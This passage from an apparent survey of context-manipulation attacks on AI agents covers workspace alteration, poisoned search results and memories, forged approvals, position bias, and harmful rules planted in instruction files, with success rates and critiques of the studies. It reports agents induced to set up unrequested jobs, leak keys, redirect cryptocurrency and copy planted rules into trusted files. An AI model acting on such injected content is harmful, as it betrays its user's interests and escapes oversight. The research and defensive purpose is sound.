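| Transport | Data on its way, and the address the client connects to | 71.4% | 25.2% and 100% |

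These surfaces only partly separate what the model can see from what it can't. For example, crafted tool responses count as a client attack although the model reads them, and one of the three transport attacks works by persuading the model to use a remote-access tool.

The results for individual attacks are more informative than the averages. Exploiting flaws in the client software succeeded in every trial with every model, and so did redirecting the client's connection, which the models can't observe. Crafted tool responses succeeded in 20% of trials with Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and in every trial with Gemini 3.1, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5 Mini. A better model would help against the crafted responses but not against the redirection. Without the redirection attack, the transport average drops from 71% to 57%, slightly below the figure for the model surface. The averages depend heavily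 on which attacks are in the benchmark, and Birhan and colleagues warn against using them to rank the surfaces.

A smaller experiment with eight attacks and four models supports the same conclusion. The researchers added scanners that checked the user's task, the tool descriptions and the tool responses for signs of an attack. The mean success rate fell from 80.6% to 41.2%, but redirection still succeeded every time because nothing in the scanned text revealed it. Each scenario ran only once per setting, so these figures are rough. In the main benchmark, a language model judged the outcome for 15 of the 25 attack types, and a second judge agreed with it in 84% of the trials they both scored.

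### An ordinary request in an altered workspace

In the work of Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Agent Execution Contexts*, the user always asks for something harmless. They studied OpenClaw, an agent that works with the user's files and programs. Before the agent starts, the attacker alters something in its surroundings, such as a file, a skill, a memory entry or a setting. A program called DeepTrap searches for the most effective alteration p:

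maximise E[J_risk] over p, subject to E[J_task] ≥ η_t and E[J_stealth] ≥ η_s

J_risk measures how far the agent did what the attacker wanted, J_task whether it still completed the user's task, and J_stealth how hard the attack would be to notice. The two thresholds η exclude attacks that disrupt the user's task too much or are too easy to notice. The expectation E averages over runs because the same alteration can have different effects each time. In practice, DeepTrap uses a weighted sum of the three scores. One language model proposes alterations, and OpenClaw runs with each. Fixed checks and a second model then score the full record of files opened and tools called. The best alterations go on to the next round.

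This search produced 42 test cases, seven in each of six categories such as privacy leaks and tool abuse. Yao and colleagues developed the cases against Qwen3.5-Plus and then tried them on nine models. They report graded scores between 0 and 1, which are not success rates. Averaged over the six categories, DeepSeek-v4-Flash had the highest attack score, at 0.89, with a task score of 0.96. GPT-5.4 had an attack score of 0.70 and a task score of 0.83. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack score, 0.38, but its task score was only 0.61, perhaps because it sometimes stopped the task when something looked wrong.

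In one case, the user asked the agent to check a web server by following a written procedure, to which the attacker had added a step. The agent reported the server's status as expected, but it also set up a scheduled job that the user hadn't asked for. In another case, a tool for checking writing style produced a sensible report with the user's access keys hidden in it. The harmful step was in the tool's code, and the model only had to run it, so this case is closer to ordinary malicious software. The altered procedure worked because the model read it.

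Both cases show that a run can be unsafe even when the answer is satisfactory. The scores are weaker evidence of how often such attacks would succeed, because the search selected for cases that worked and the main results don't include scores for the same tasks in clean workspaces. The scores also depend on the grading method. For attacks that redirected the agent's workflow, a language-model judge gave an average of 0.88 and a script of fixed checks gave 0.70. For attacks involving encoded instructions, the judge gave 0.63 and the script gave 0.83.

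### Comments that ask for insecure code

Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026), in *Hidden in the Comments*, tested what code models do when a comment asks for something insecure. They gave ten open models, with 3 to 13 billion parameters, 700 unfinished pieces of web-application code. Each piece had a comment describing an insecure way to finish it, such as running an operating-system command supplied by a visitor. For comparison, each model also completed 700 ordinary programming tasks. Detection tools found at least one weakness of medium or higher severity in 77.4 to 92.3% of the completions with insecure comments, depending on the model, and in 1.7 to 5.1% of the ordinary ones. Training a model to follow instructions made little difference, with an average of 84.5% for models with such training and 86.5% for those without.

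The comparison exaggerates the effect of the comments because all the unfinished web code passed visitors' input to a sensitive operation, while most of the ordinary tasks left little room for a security flaw. Munir and colleagues acknowledge this and say that isolating the effect would require versions of the same code that differ only in the comment.

The prompt is a bigger problem for treating the results as evidence of manipulation. Munir and colleagues told the model to complete every part marked with a TODO comment, so the insecure comment was effectively the user's own request. In a real attack, the comment would be in an imported file while the user asked for something else. They didn't measure that situation, and they tested models without the harness of a commercial assistant. Their results do show that these models will write insecure code when a comment contains instructions to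 do so. The override-file demonstration with Codex is only one case, but it's closer to a real attack because the reviewer's task and the submitted code stayed the same and only the attacker's instructions were added or removed.

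## Can an adversary steer a decision without giving an instruction?

An adversary can write instructions in a comment to request insecure code, or in an override file to tell a reviewer to skip a folder. Birch could influence the office manager's assistant without giving any instructions. It could advertise a ten-year warranty that it doesn't offer, or make only true statements but pay a marketplace to list its chairs first. It could fill its page with unrelated text that makes the assistant more likely to get a sum wrong. It could also state that the office's finance department has already approved Birch, so that a comparison seems unnecessary.

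A filter that searches for commands would find nothing in any of these. *AI Agent Traps*, a Google DeepMind taxonomy of attacks on web agents by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, has a separate category, semantic manipulation, for content that corrupts an agent's reasoning "without issuing overt commands".

### False evidence

In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) tested false evidence on agents that do scientific research. They made corrupted copies of existing datasets on five topics, including hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars, by inventing rows, columns or whole supplementary datasets and writing misleading descriptions of the data. They then asked three coding agents to research each topic, without mentioning any dataset. The agents searched platforms such as GitHub and Kaggle, where they could find the corrupted copies. To keep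 the false data off the open web, the researchers stored it in private repositories and altered the platforms' responses so that the repositories looked public to the agents.

The agent's final report contained the false finding with no caveat in 49.6% of 450 runs. The rate was 62.0% for Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 55.3% for Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 and 31.3% for Codex with GPT-5.5. Agents retrieved the corrupted data in 84.2% of all runs but flagged the manipulation in only 6%.

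Each topic had two corrupted versions, one that refuted a hypothesis and one that exaggerated the support for it. The two versions succeeded about equally often. An agent might have reached one of these conclusions without any false data, but not both.

Access to the genuine data didn't reliably help. Some agents retrieved both versions, questioned the methods behind the genuine one, and accepted the fabricated one. Some also gave the fabricated data credentials that weren't in its description, such as coming from a pre-registered study (one whose plan was published in advance).

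The attack contains no commands to detect, so a defence has to examine the evidence itself. When Gyevnár and colleagues gave the agents a procedure for auditing data, the attack's full-success rate fell to zero. The most useful warning signs were conflicts with related datasets and simple statistical anomalies, such as impossible values. A forger who knew about the audit could try to avoid both, and the experiment doesn't show how well the audit would work against such a forger.

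False evidence can also be a single sentence. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studied agents that run many web searches and then write a report with citations. The researchers gave these agents 176 questions in 11 groups and found that different questions on the same topic kept leading to the same few Reddit threads, wiki pages and videos. Anyone can add a comment to such a thread. In one test, the researchers added a sentence praising a restaurant that doesn't exist to the search snippet of a Reddit post about food in Austin. They changed the snippet on its way to the agent and left Reddit itself untouched. The agent's report described the restaurant as highly recommended and cited the post.

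Altering one snippet, by as few as 13 words, succeeded 38 to 51% of the time against three open research systems. The paper's abstract defines this rate as the share of reports that cited the planted text, but the introduction defines it as the share that mentioned the promoted name, among runs in which the search engine returned the altered snippet. According to the abstract, the search engine returned the snippet in 57 to 76% of runs, so by the introduction's definition the overall rate would be somewhere between 22 and 39%. Zhang and colleagues couldn't fully test commercial systems without planting false content on the live web.

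The sentence about the restaurant was grammatically a command, since it urged readers to choose the place. But many genuine restaurant tips do the same, so a filter that removed every such sentence would remove much of what the agent was looking for. Dropping every user-written page blocked the attack but made the reports worse.

Earlier experiments used fixed document collections. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search step picks the few passages in a collection that best match the question and adds them to the context. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) reports that five planted texts per question, in a collection of 2.7 million, produced the attacker's answer to 97% of the targeted questions. Because the model read only the retrieved passages, those five texts could be most of what it read. According to *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), this attack works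 only if the planted passages outnumber those that contain the correct answer.

The restaurant attack didn't need a majority, probably because the question was open-ended. A request for good restaurants has no single correct answer for the other passages to repeat, so one comment can add a name without contradicting them. Requests to recommend a supplier are open-ended in the same way.

When sources need to agree, an attacker can fake the agreement. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a test collection of 72,039 genuine pages to which researchers added 770 false ones at each of three levels of difficulty. The false pages were isolated at the lowest level but cited one another as support at higher levels. An agent that counts sources without checking whether they are independent would mistake these citations for corroboration.

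### True evidence, chosen and arranged

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues tested how the order of products affects what shopping agents buy. They built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four, and had an agent choose one to buy. For each of eight product types, such as staplers and office lamps, they generated 500 pages, shuffling the positions and randomly varying the prices, ratings, review counts and badges. Any effect of position therefore couldn't come from better products appearing higher up.

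They fitted a standard model of choice, in which each product j has a score Uⱼ and

P(agent chooses j) = exp(Uⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Uₖ)

where the sum runs over all the products on the page. Anything that adds β to a product's score multiplies its odds by exp(β). For Claude Sonnet 4, the top row added 1.22 compared with the bottom row, which multiplies the odds by 3.4. Suppose the same numbers held for a choice between Alder and Birch, with equally good offers displayed one above the other. The upper one would win 77% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4, 74% with GPT-4.1 and 59% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

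The models differed more over columns. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the leftmost column, and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the middle two. When Google replaced the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top. Position still mattered when the agent received a plain ranked list without images, and an instruction to ignore position made little difference.

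These models are from 2025, and later models may have different preferences. An adversary would also need to know which model the buyer uses. A marketplace that sells its top positions could find out by trying several arrangements, as the researchers did.

Suppliers don't usually control the order in which products appear, but they control their own descriptions. Allouah and colleagues had a second model rewrite one product's description to appeal more to the buying agent. They gave it the competitors' market shares and told it not to invent features. They then compared 200 purchases made with the old description to 200 made with the new one, using the same sequence of page layouts. The product's share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. The share didn't change significantly in three quarters of the pairings of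 product type and model. In the rest, it rose by 9 to 24 points.

An adversary can also keep true evidence out of the context. If a search step returns five passages, a planted document that ranks third pushes out the passage that would have come fifth. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) measures this loss separately from whether the model later obeys anything in the planted document. Filtering out the planted document after the search doesn't bring back the missing passage unless the system searches again.

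The loss can grow when an agent plans its searches as it goes. *FORGE* (2026) points out that what a research agent reads early influences its next questions, so one misleading document can lead it to more of the attacker's pages. If Birch's page leads the assistant to treat warranties as the main issue in office furniture, the next searches will be about warranties, and Alder's faster delivery may never come up.

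Filters usually examine one passage at a time, but each passage in this kind of attack may be true and ordinary. The adversary steers the decision by choosing which passages to include and where they appear.

### Text that has nothing to do with the question

Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) reported in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* that adding a remark about how much cats sleep to any maths problem more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer. Their detailed results don't support this for DeepSeek R1, the stronger of the two models whose errors they measured. They used a cheaper model to search for distracting sentences, then tried three of them on 225 problems. The remark about cats left R1's error rate unchanged. Advice about saving money multiplied it by 1.7, and a question suggesting a wrong answer doubled it, though that question is a misleading hint rather than irrelevant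 text.

The paper's main figure is a rise in R1's errors from 1.5% to 4.5%. Rajeev and colleagues counted a problem as wrong if any of the three sentences led to a wrong answer, which gave the model three chances to fail. If 1.5% is the error rate for a single attempt, and errors are independent, three attempts at the unaltered problem would produce at least one error 4.4% of the time. Errors probably cluster on the hardest problems, so the fair comparison is somewhat lower, but at least part of the apparent tripling comes from this way of counting.

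*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that irrelevant text harms performance. The researchers took questions from 11 existing tests of retrieval, reasoning, alignment and tool use. They added a random document, a random chat history, or a passage that a language model had written to look relevant without helping to each question. The table shows average scores out of 100 for three of the seven models.

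| Model | Nothing added | Random document | Random chat | Relevant-looking passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |

These are harmonic means, which give extra weight to the lowest scores, but some individual drops were also large. On a simulated customer-service job for a shop, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 74.8 to 40.0 when the request came with a random chat. Tools such as search improved models' scores on clean questions but lowered them when the context contained extra text.

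In their table, Lee and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on a test of social bias fell from 94.0 to 60.5 with relevant-looking passages, to 84.0 with a random chat, and to 90.0 with a random document. They wrongly cite the fall to 60.5 as evidence that random text alone is enough to cause misaligned behaviour.

Distraction is of limited use to an attacker because it makes answers worse without determining which wrong answer the model gives. It would help Birch if Alder's advantage depended on a calculation that a distracted assistant would get wrong, such as the total cost over five years. But some irrelevant text pushes decisions in a predictable direction. Franklin and colleagues cite an experiment in which shopping agents that read distressing stories before choosing groceries within a budget reliably made less nutritious choices.

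Web pages are full of unrelated text, such as menus and adverts, so its presence isn't suspicious. A relevance filter might remove the random documents but would probably keep the relevant-looking passages, which did the most damage to all three models in the table.

### A false account of the situation

In November 2025, Anthropic reported on an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, whose operators had presented their work to Claude as legitimate security testing. The operators gave Claude instructions, but they lied about the circumstances, which made the instructions look like ones a security firm might properly give. Looking for weaknesses in a company's network is routine work if the company has agreed to it and usually a crime if it hasn't. The command can be identical in both cases, so a filter would need information about whether the company had agreed.

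The case shows that real attackers thought the story was worth telling, but not how much it contributed, because there is no comparison with the same requests made without it. Franklin and colleagues describe similar attempts to get past models that check other models' work, for instance by labelling a phishing email as a security exercise. They cite surveys in which many successful jailbreaks used such framing, but the surveys don't show how much the framing contributed either. In Ye and colleagues' experiments with forged reasoning, absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones, so the quality of the story may matter less than one would expect.

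The badges in the shopping experiments come closer to a controlled test because Allouah and colleagues assigned them at random, so a badge contained no real information about the product. An "Overall Pick" badge, which implies that the marketplace has already compared the options, raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to 24% with Claude Sonnet 4, 20% with GPT-4.1 and 43% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A label saying that only a few items were left, a common way to hurry human shoppers, had no clear effect on Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the label made selection less likely, reducing a 10% chance to about 7% under the fitted model.

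These agents responded strongly to a claim that someone had already approved the product, but not to urgency. Birch can't give itself a marketplace's badge without forging one, but it can write on its own page that the office has approved it as a supplier. This would be especially effective if the manager had asked the assistant to order from Birch once finance approved. The assistant would then take her condition as met and place the order on her own instruction. *ARGUS* calls this condition injection and makes it a separate class of attack in its benchmark.

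### When does informing become manipulating?

A company that writes an honest product page is also trying to make the outcome it wants more likely. The broad definition of context manipulation excludes this only by requiring an adversary, which leaves open what makes Birch an adversary and not just a company with good chairs. The criterion in *ARGUS*, that the added text changes the agent's action, doesn't settle this either. True information also changes decisions, which is why people put it in the context.

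Four criteria for manipulation seem plausible, but each gives the wrong answer in some cases: the text is false, its author conceals something, the author had no right to put it there, or the text harms the user.

| Case | False? | Concealed? | No right to add it? | Harms the user? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Reddit user recommends a restaurant that doesn't exist | Yes | The motive is | Depends on the forum's rules | Yes |
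| Birch adds true but irrelevant remarks to make the assistant miscalculate | No | The purpose is | No | Yes, if the sum comes out wrong |
| Birch forges a badge for chairs that really are the best | Yes | The forgery is | Yes | No |
| An outsider breaks into Birch's site and posts a genuine safety recall | No | Perhaps the author | Yes | No, it helps |
| Birch rewrites a true description to suit AI buyers | No | No | No | Only if Alder's offer was better |

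Falsehood is the easiest criterion to defend, but it misses distraction and paid ordering, and it would count an honest mistake in Alder's price list as manipulation.

An adversary can change a decision by hiding that a placement is paid for, even if every statement about the product is true. In the shopping experiments, a "Sponsored" label reduced a product's chance of selection from 10% to between 8 and 9%. But text can be invisible for good reasons, such as the labels web developers add for screen readers, which sighted visitors never see.

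Checking whether a source has authority is a good test for instructions, because a supplier such as Birch has no right to tell the manager's assistant to place an order. The test works less well for evidence, because Birch has a right to describe its own chairs but may describe them inaccurately.

Harm depends on the outcome. A forged badge may lead the manager to buy excellent chairs, and a manager who reads honest reviews may still end up with poor ones.

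A better test is whether the manager would still want the text to influence the decision if she knew who wrote it, why, and how it affects the model. A genuine ten-year warranty passes, even though Birch advertises it to win the order. Invented reviews, a false approval and distracting remarks all fail. A place in the top row also fails if it helps only because the model tends to pick that row. A program given only the text can't apply this test, because the answer depends on facts about the world and the model.

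The rewritten descriptions are the hardest case. The gain is fair if the new version includes a useful fact that the old one left out, such as that a lamp can be dimmed. But the manager has no reason to accept the result if the new version only gives the same facts in phrases that happen to appeal to GPT-4.1. The experiment by Allouah and colleagues didn't separate these two effects, which would require comparing several wordings of identical facts.

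## How can one manipulation outlast the conversation?

A false note in an assistant's memory can outlast the page it came from. If the assistant records that the office has a standing arrangement with Birch, the note will still be there when the manager asks about desks six months later, even if Birch has since restored its page to plain facts.

### Writing, retrieving and using a memory

Three things have to happen for this to work. The system must write the false content to memory, retrieve it in a later session and act on it there. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, describe the process with two equations:

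M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

M is the stored memory before the first session, and U is everything the user supplies in that session, including attached documents. The function W determines what to add to M, producing the new memory M′. In a later session, the user supplies U′, R selects memories to put into the context, and the model G produces the answer y. The attack works only if W outputs the planted memory, R selects it, and y then serves the attacker. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an attack can do very well at one stage and still fail overall.

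The writing stage depends on the kind of memory. With saved notes, the model selects what to write down, or a separate program extracts facts from the conversation. With conversation history, the harness may store everything without selecting anything. Summaries come from compaction, in which the harness has the model condense a long conversation before it outgrows the context window. A planted sentence survives compaction if the summary includes it. A web agent's task plan lasts only until the job is done, but the agent rereads it while working.

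Assistants also differ in how they retrieve memories. Some put every stored memory into each new context, while others search for memories that resemble the request or have a second model choose. One memory can also affect later ones. In the *MemoryDojo* (2026) benchmark, the system updates its memory from the record of each session, including tool results. One poisoned result can therefore influence a later session, and the record of that session then goes into memory too.

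### A payment redirected from another platform

ElizaOS is an open-source framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. Patlan and colleagues connected one of its agents to an X account and a cryptocurrency wallet. They began with an ordinary prompt injection, a reply on X asking the agent to send 0.001 ether to an address they supplied. The agent sent it, first on Sepolia, a test network whose coins have no value, and then on the main Ethereum network with real money. The researchers stopped this attack by wrapping outside text in tags and telling the model to treat it as data.

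They then got past that defence through memory. ElizaOS stores conversation history from every user and platform in one database and loads recent parts of it when it handles new requests. This is useful for an agent that serves an online community, which should remember what members discussed, but it means that anyone who can talk to the agent can also write to the memory it uses for everyone else.

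In a demonstration on 4 March 2025, a user of the chat platform Discord sent the agent a message that imitated the format of the agent's stored history. It contained a rule, supposedly from an administrator, that all transfers must go to one address, then an invented reply in which the agent accepted the rule, and finally a question about flowers. The agent answered the question and saved the whole message.

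Minutes later, a user on X asked the agent to send 0.001 ether to a different address. ElizaOS loaded the shared history, including the forged entries, and the agent sent the coins to the attacker. This was a staged demonstration on the test network, so nobody lost money. The agent's reply named the address it was paying, but a user who noticed the switch would have been too late, because blockchain transfers can't be reversed.

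ElizaOS carried out the first two stages itself by saving the message and automatically reloading it. Only the last stage depended on the model, and neither the model nor ElizaOS checked who had written the entries.

### Testing the last stage alone

Patlan and colleagues built a benchmark called CrAIBench to measure how often models act on false memories. Its main part has 135 multi-step cryptocurrency tasks, such as checking a price and then placing an order, and 564 attacks on them. An attack might change which token the agent buys or how it votes on a proposal.

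The researchers tested prompt injection and memory injection separately, using the same core attack text in both tests. For prompt injection, they put the text into data returned by the agent's tools and switched the memory off. For memory injection, they left the tool data clean and put the text into a block introduced as a summary of the agent's past plans and actions.

Memory injection succeeded more often than prompt injection on all four models: GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. Prompt injection almost never worked on Claude Sonnet 3.7, but memory injection still succeeded in 55.1% of cases against the strongest reasoning model tested, which appears to be the same model. All four models date from 2024 and early 2025.

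The gap between the two rates probably overstates how much more the models trusted memory. The researchers wrapped the prompt injections in a conspicuous message that addressed the model by name and was labelled important, but introduced the false memories with one neutral sentence. They chose that message because it had worked best in an earlier benchmark. A newer model might have learned to recognise it, in which case some of the gap comes from the message's wording. The 55.1% rate doesn't account for the first two stages, because the benchmark places the memory directly in the context.

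Warnings in the system prompt greatly reduced prompt injection but were much less effective against false memories. One version of the warning told the agent to ask the user before any financial transaction. Some of the false memories included a reason to skip this step, for example that a vote was already approved and needed no confirmation.

Fine-tuning worked much better than a defensive system prompt. The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, a small open model, on 2,199 blockchain requests with false memories added and 3,000 ordinary requests, each paired with a short piece of correct reasoning. They then tested it on 31 single-step tasks with 121 memory attacks. The attack success rate fell from 85.1% to 1.7%, and the share of attacked tasks completed as the user wanted rose from 44.6% to 85.1%. When the untrained model was given the defensive prompt instead, 55.4% of attacks still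 succeeded and correct completions fell to 19.0%.

The reasoning examples mattered. In the later conference version by Patlan and colleagues, a model trained without them still followed 8.3% of the attacks. But the test used a fixed set of attacks of the kind covered in training, and no multi-step tasks. An attacker who could study the trained model and revise the false memories might succeed more than 1.7% of the time.

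### Adding a step to the plan

In June 2025, members of the same team applied the idea to agents that browse the web. *Context manipulation attacks* tests Agent-E, in which one model (GPT-4o in these tests) writes a plan and checks progress against it while another operates the browser. The researchers inserted steps directly into the stored plan.

They compared three levels of fit between the inserted step and the user's task. Suppose the user asks for a recipe and the attacker wants her home address. At the lowest level, the inserted step tells the agent to send the address to an outside site. At the second, the attacker first connects the step to the subject of the task. At the third, called context chaining, each step gives a reason for the next: find restaurants that serve the dish, look up the user's address to see which is closest, and send the address to the attacker's site as part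 of the search.

On tasks where the attacker wanted private data, the success rates were 0%, 35.6% and 53.3%. Agent-E's planner compares the plan with the user's request as it goes, so a step unrelated to the request stands out. The chained version also gives the agent an apparent reason to open the private data.

Whether the step was related to the task mattered less when the task gave the agent little to check an answer against. When asked for an opinion, such as which technology product is most influential, the agent gave the attacker's answer in 70.7% of runs with an unrelated step and 94.7% with a related one. For factual questions, the rates were 0% and 18.7%.

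Browser-use, a simpler agent with no separate planner, did worse than Agent-E in a second test on 45 browsing tasks. Unconnected injections into its memory succeeded 19% of the time and chained ones 63%, compared with 46% for chained injections into Agent-E's plan. These rates are for an attacker who can already edit the stored plan or memory. In the second test, a language model also wrote each injection based on what the agent had done so far. Birch would have to guess the manager's task to tailor an injection as closely.

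### From a document to a later action

The 2025 experiments mostly began with the false memory in place. Pulipaka and colleagues started instead with a document the user gives the assistant, and measured each stage with six models from 2026. Their attacker tries to make the assistant save a false statement about the user, such as a preference for a certain brand or a wish to have exported files uploaded to a certain server. The attacker can't see or edit the memory and takes no part in the later conversation.

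One language model proposed wordings for the attack and another criticised the ones that failed, until they had a template that worked across many documents. The researchers tested it on 700 pairs, each consisting of a document and a false memory. In 500 pairs the memory concerned the user's preferences or beliefs, and in the other 200 it was meant to change what an agent does with its tools.

For the later stages, they mixed false memories with genuine ones and started new sessions without the document. Half the new requests were related to the false memory. A separate model chose which memories to retrieve. The table gives the results for systems in which the assistant writes its own memories. The last two columns cover agent tasks related to the false memory.

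| Model | Written: preference or belief | Written: agent action | Retrieved | Acted on, once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |

The 60 to 89% in the last column is the paper's headline result for later sessions. It is described as the retrieval rate in the introduction, but according to the results table, it is how often the agent acted on the memory once it was retrieved. For unrelated agent tasks, the system retrieved the memory only 13 to 18% of the time, and when it did, the agent acted on the memory 6 to 17% of the time. A false note about a furniture supplier is therefore unlikely to have any effect until someone asks about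 furniture, which also makes it hard to notice before then.

The models differed most at the writing stage. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely saved a memory meant to change an agent's actions, and it openly refused more often than the other models did. But it acted on 60% of such memories once they were in its context. Across all three stages, attacks on related agent tasks succeeded between 3% and 66% of the time, depending on the model.

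The harness also affected the writing rate. GPT-5.5 saved far fewer false memories when the researchers presented documents and memory tools in the style of Claude's or Gemini's harness. When a separate program did the writing, its rate for preferences and beliefs fell from 99.8% to 75.0%. The researchers also tried 25 attacks by hand in each of three live products, and 24 produced the false memory in ChatGPT and 24 in Claude. They chose these from attacks that had already worked, so the results show that the attack can work in real products but don't measure how often it typically succeeds.

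An optimised set of instructions about what not to save cut the share of false memories that GPT-5.5 saved from 99.8% to 1.2%. When the attacker revised the template with access to the defended prompt, GPT-5.5 saved 15.2% and Kimi K2.6 still saved 64.6%. These results seem to contradict CrAIBench on system prompts, but the attacks were tested at different stages. While a false statement is still in a document, the model has some chance of recognising it as outside material. CrAIBench presented its false statements as the agent's own history, by which point the model no longer had that chance.

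### What agents choose to keep

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) examines how an agent's design affects what it saves, and identifies four channels through which content reaches long-term memory. An agent may carry out an explicit request to remember something, follow a standing instruction to save whatever seems useful, compact a long conversation, or turn a finished job into a reusable skill. In the last case, a step the attacker inserted becomes part of a procedure the agent will repeat on similar jobs. If the agent also refines its skills with use, each run that ends without an error can make the bad step look more reliable.

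Their benchmark, MPBench, has 3,240 cases in six classes of attack. The researchers ran it on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both using the open model GPT-OSS-120B. They checked each agent's memory after the first session and made a related request in a second one. In the table, "written" is the share of all cases in which the false content reached memory. "Used later" is the share of those written cases in which the content affected the second session, so this figure combines retrieval and use.

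| Attack | OpenClaw: written | OpenClaw: used later | Hermes: written | Hermes: used later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An open request to remember something | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| A request that takes effect when the user says something like "yes" | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| A claim repeated until the summary includes it | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| A false fact that looks worth saving | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
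| A false record of a past success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| A bad step in a job that becomes a skill | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.3% | 61.7% |
| Average | 34.3% | 17.4% | 66.7% | 64.7% |

Both agents ran the same model, so the large differences between them come from their harnesses. Hermes saves to memory more readily, and it compacts its memory at only 2,200 characters, which an attacker can easily reach with a long document. It also copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, so a false entry is always present. OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the agent decides to search for them.

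This probably also explains why Dash and colleagues found much lower later-use rates in OpenClaw than Pulipaka and colleagues, who also ran their agent tasks in OpenClaw but had a separate model pick out relevant memories. The two studies also used different models, which may have contributed. For web pages, email and chat messages, Dash and colleagues also pasted the attack into the request as a labelled block and told the agent not to trust it, which a real harness might not do.

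The best of four prompt-injection detectors caught 84% of the attacks that contained recognisable commands or repetition, but only 43% of the others, including those that use false facts.

### When the instruction is already in the file

For coding agents, long-term memory often consists of instruction files such as CLAUDE.md. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) planted harmful rules in the files of a fictional software engineer, then gave the agent routine work. One rule required every new program to include code that prints the user's private access key. Another required the use of a software package with known security flaws, and a third required the agent to recommend a particular credit card. The researchers ran each combination of model and rule ten times, and later repeated the sequence with an unrelated session in between. The last column shows how often the rule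 was still in the files after that longer sequence.

| Agent and model | Printed the key | Installed the package | Recommended the card | Rule still there, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% | 86.7% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% | 96.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% | 50.0% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% | 73.3% |

Each rate is a rough estimate because it comes from only ten runs. For example, Haiku 4.5 printed the key in 80% of single sessions but in 60% of the first sessions of the longer sequence, even though the task was the same.

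In CrAIBench, stronger models resisted false memories better. Here, whether they did depended on the rule. GPT-5.5 never printed the key, but it recommended the card every time and did worse than GPT-5.2 overall. GPT-5.2's average was good partly because it never ran the installation, even though it accepted the rule about the package. In one case it copied the rule into AGENTS.md, the most trusted file in the workspace, which is the kind of privilege escalation that Li and colleagues describe in harnesses.

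Opus 4.7 recognised the credit card rule as an injection, ignored it and offered to delete it, but left it in place while waiting for an answer. That is reasonable caution with a user's files, but the next session might run on a weaker model that follows the rule. The agent's own work can also strengthen an attack. Haiku 4.5 printed the key in 100% of the second sessions, up from 60% in the first, and Gadgil and colleagues attribute the increase to the program it had already written, which contained the harmful code.

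Gadgil and colleagues also report that outside content rarely made an agent overwrite its own instruction files, but they mention only some attempts during an initial exploration and give no success rate. Pulipaka and colleagues reached a much higher writing rate, 99.8%, with a different attack. It targeted a memory tool whose purpose is to save facts about the user, and it used a template refined over many attempts. When they used a simpler attack, a fake user review added to the document, GPT-5.5 saved the false preference only 4.2% of the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro saved it 79.0% of the time, so a refined attack isn't necessary against every model.

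Newer models don't always follow a bad rule, even when the harness loads it every time. In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026) wrote instruction files that presented removing safety checks as good engineering. They gave 36 programming tasks to Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5, and to another agent, OpenCode, with Qwen 3.8 and with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The changes in the share of secure programs ranged from −8 to +6 percentage points, and the share rose in four of six comparisons. They also compared 204 pairs of programs, each with one program written with a bad file and one written without. In 30 pairs only one program was secure, and in 15 of those it was the one written with the bad file.

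The rules in this study discouraged a general habit, whereas those in *Bad Memory* asked for one specific action. A general rule is easier to half-follow, and an agent may skip a check without being told to. Each agent ran each task only once per file, and the researchers say a difference of fewer than six tasks could be chance. With 36 tasks, they could have missed an effect of up to about 14 percentage points.

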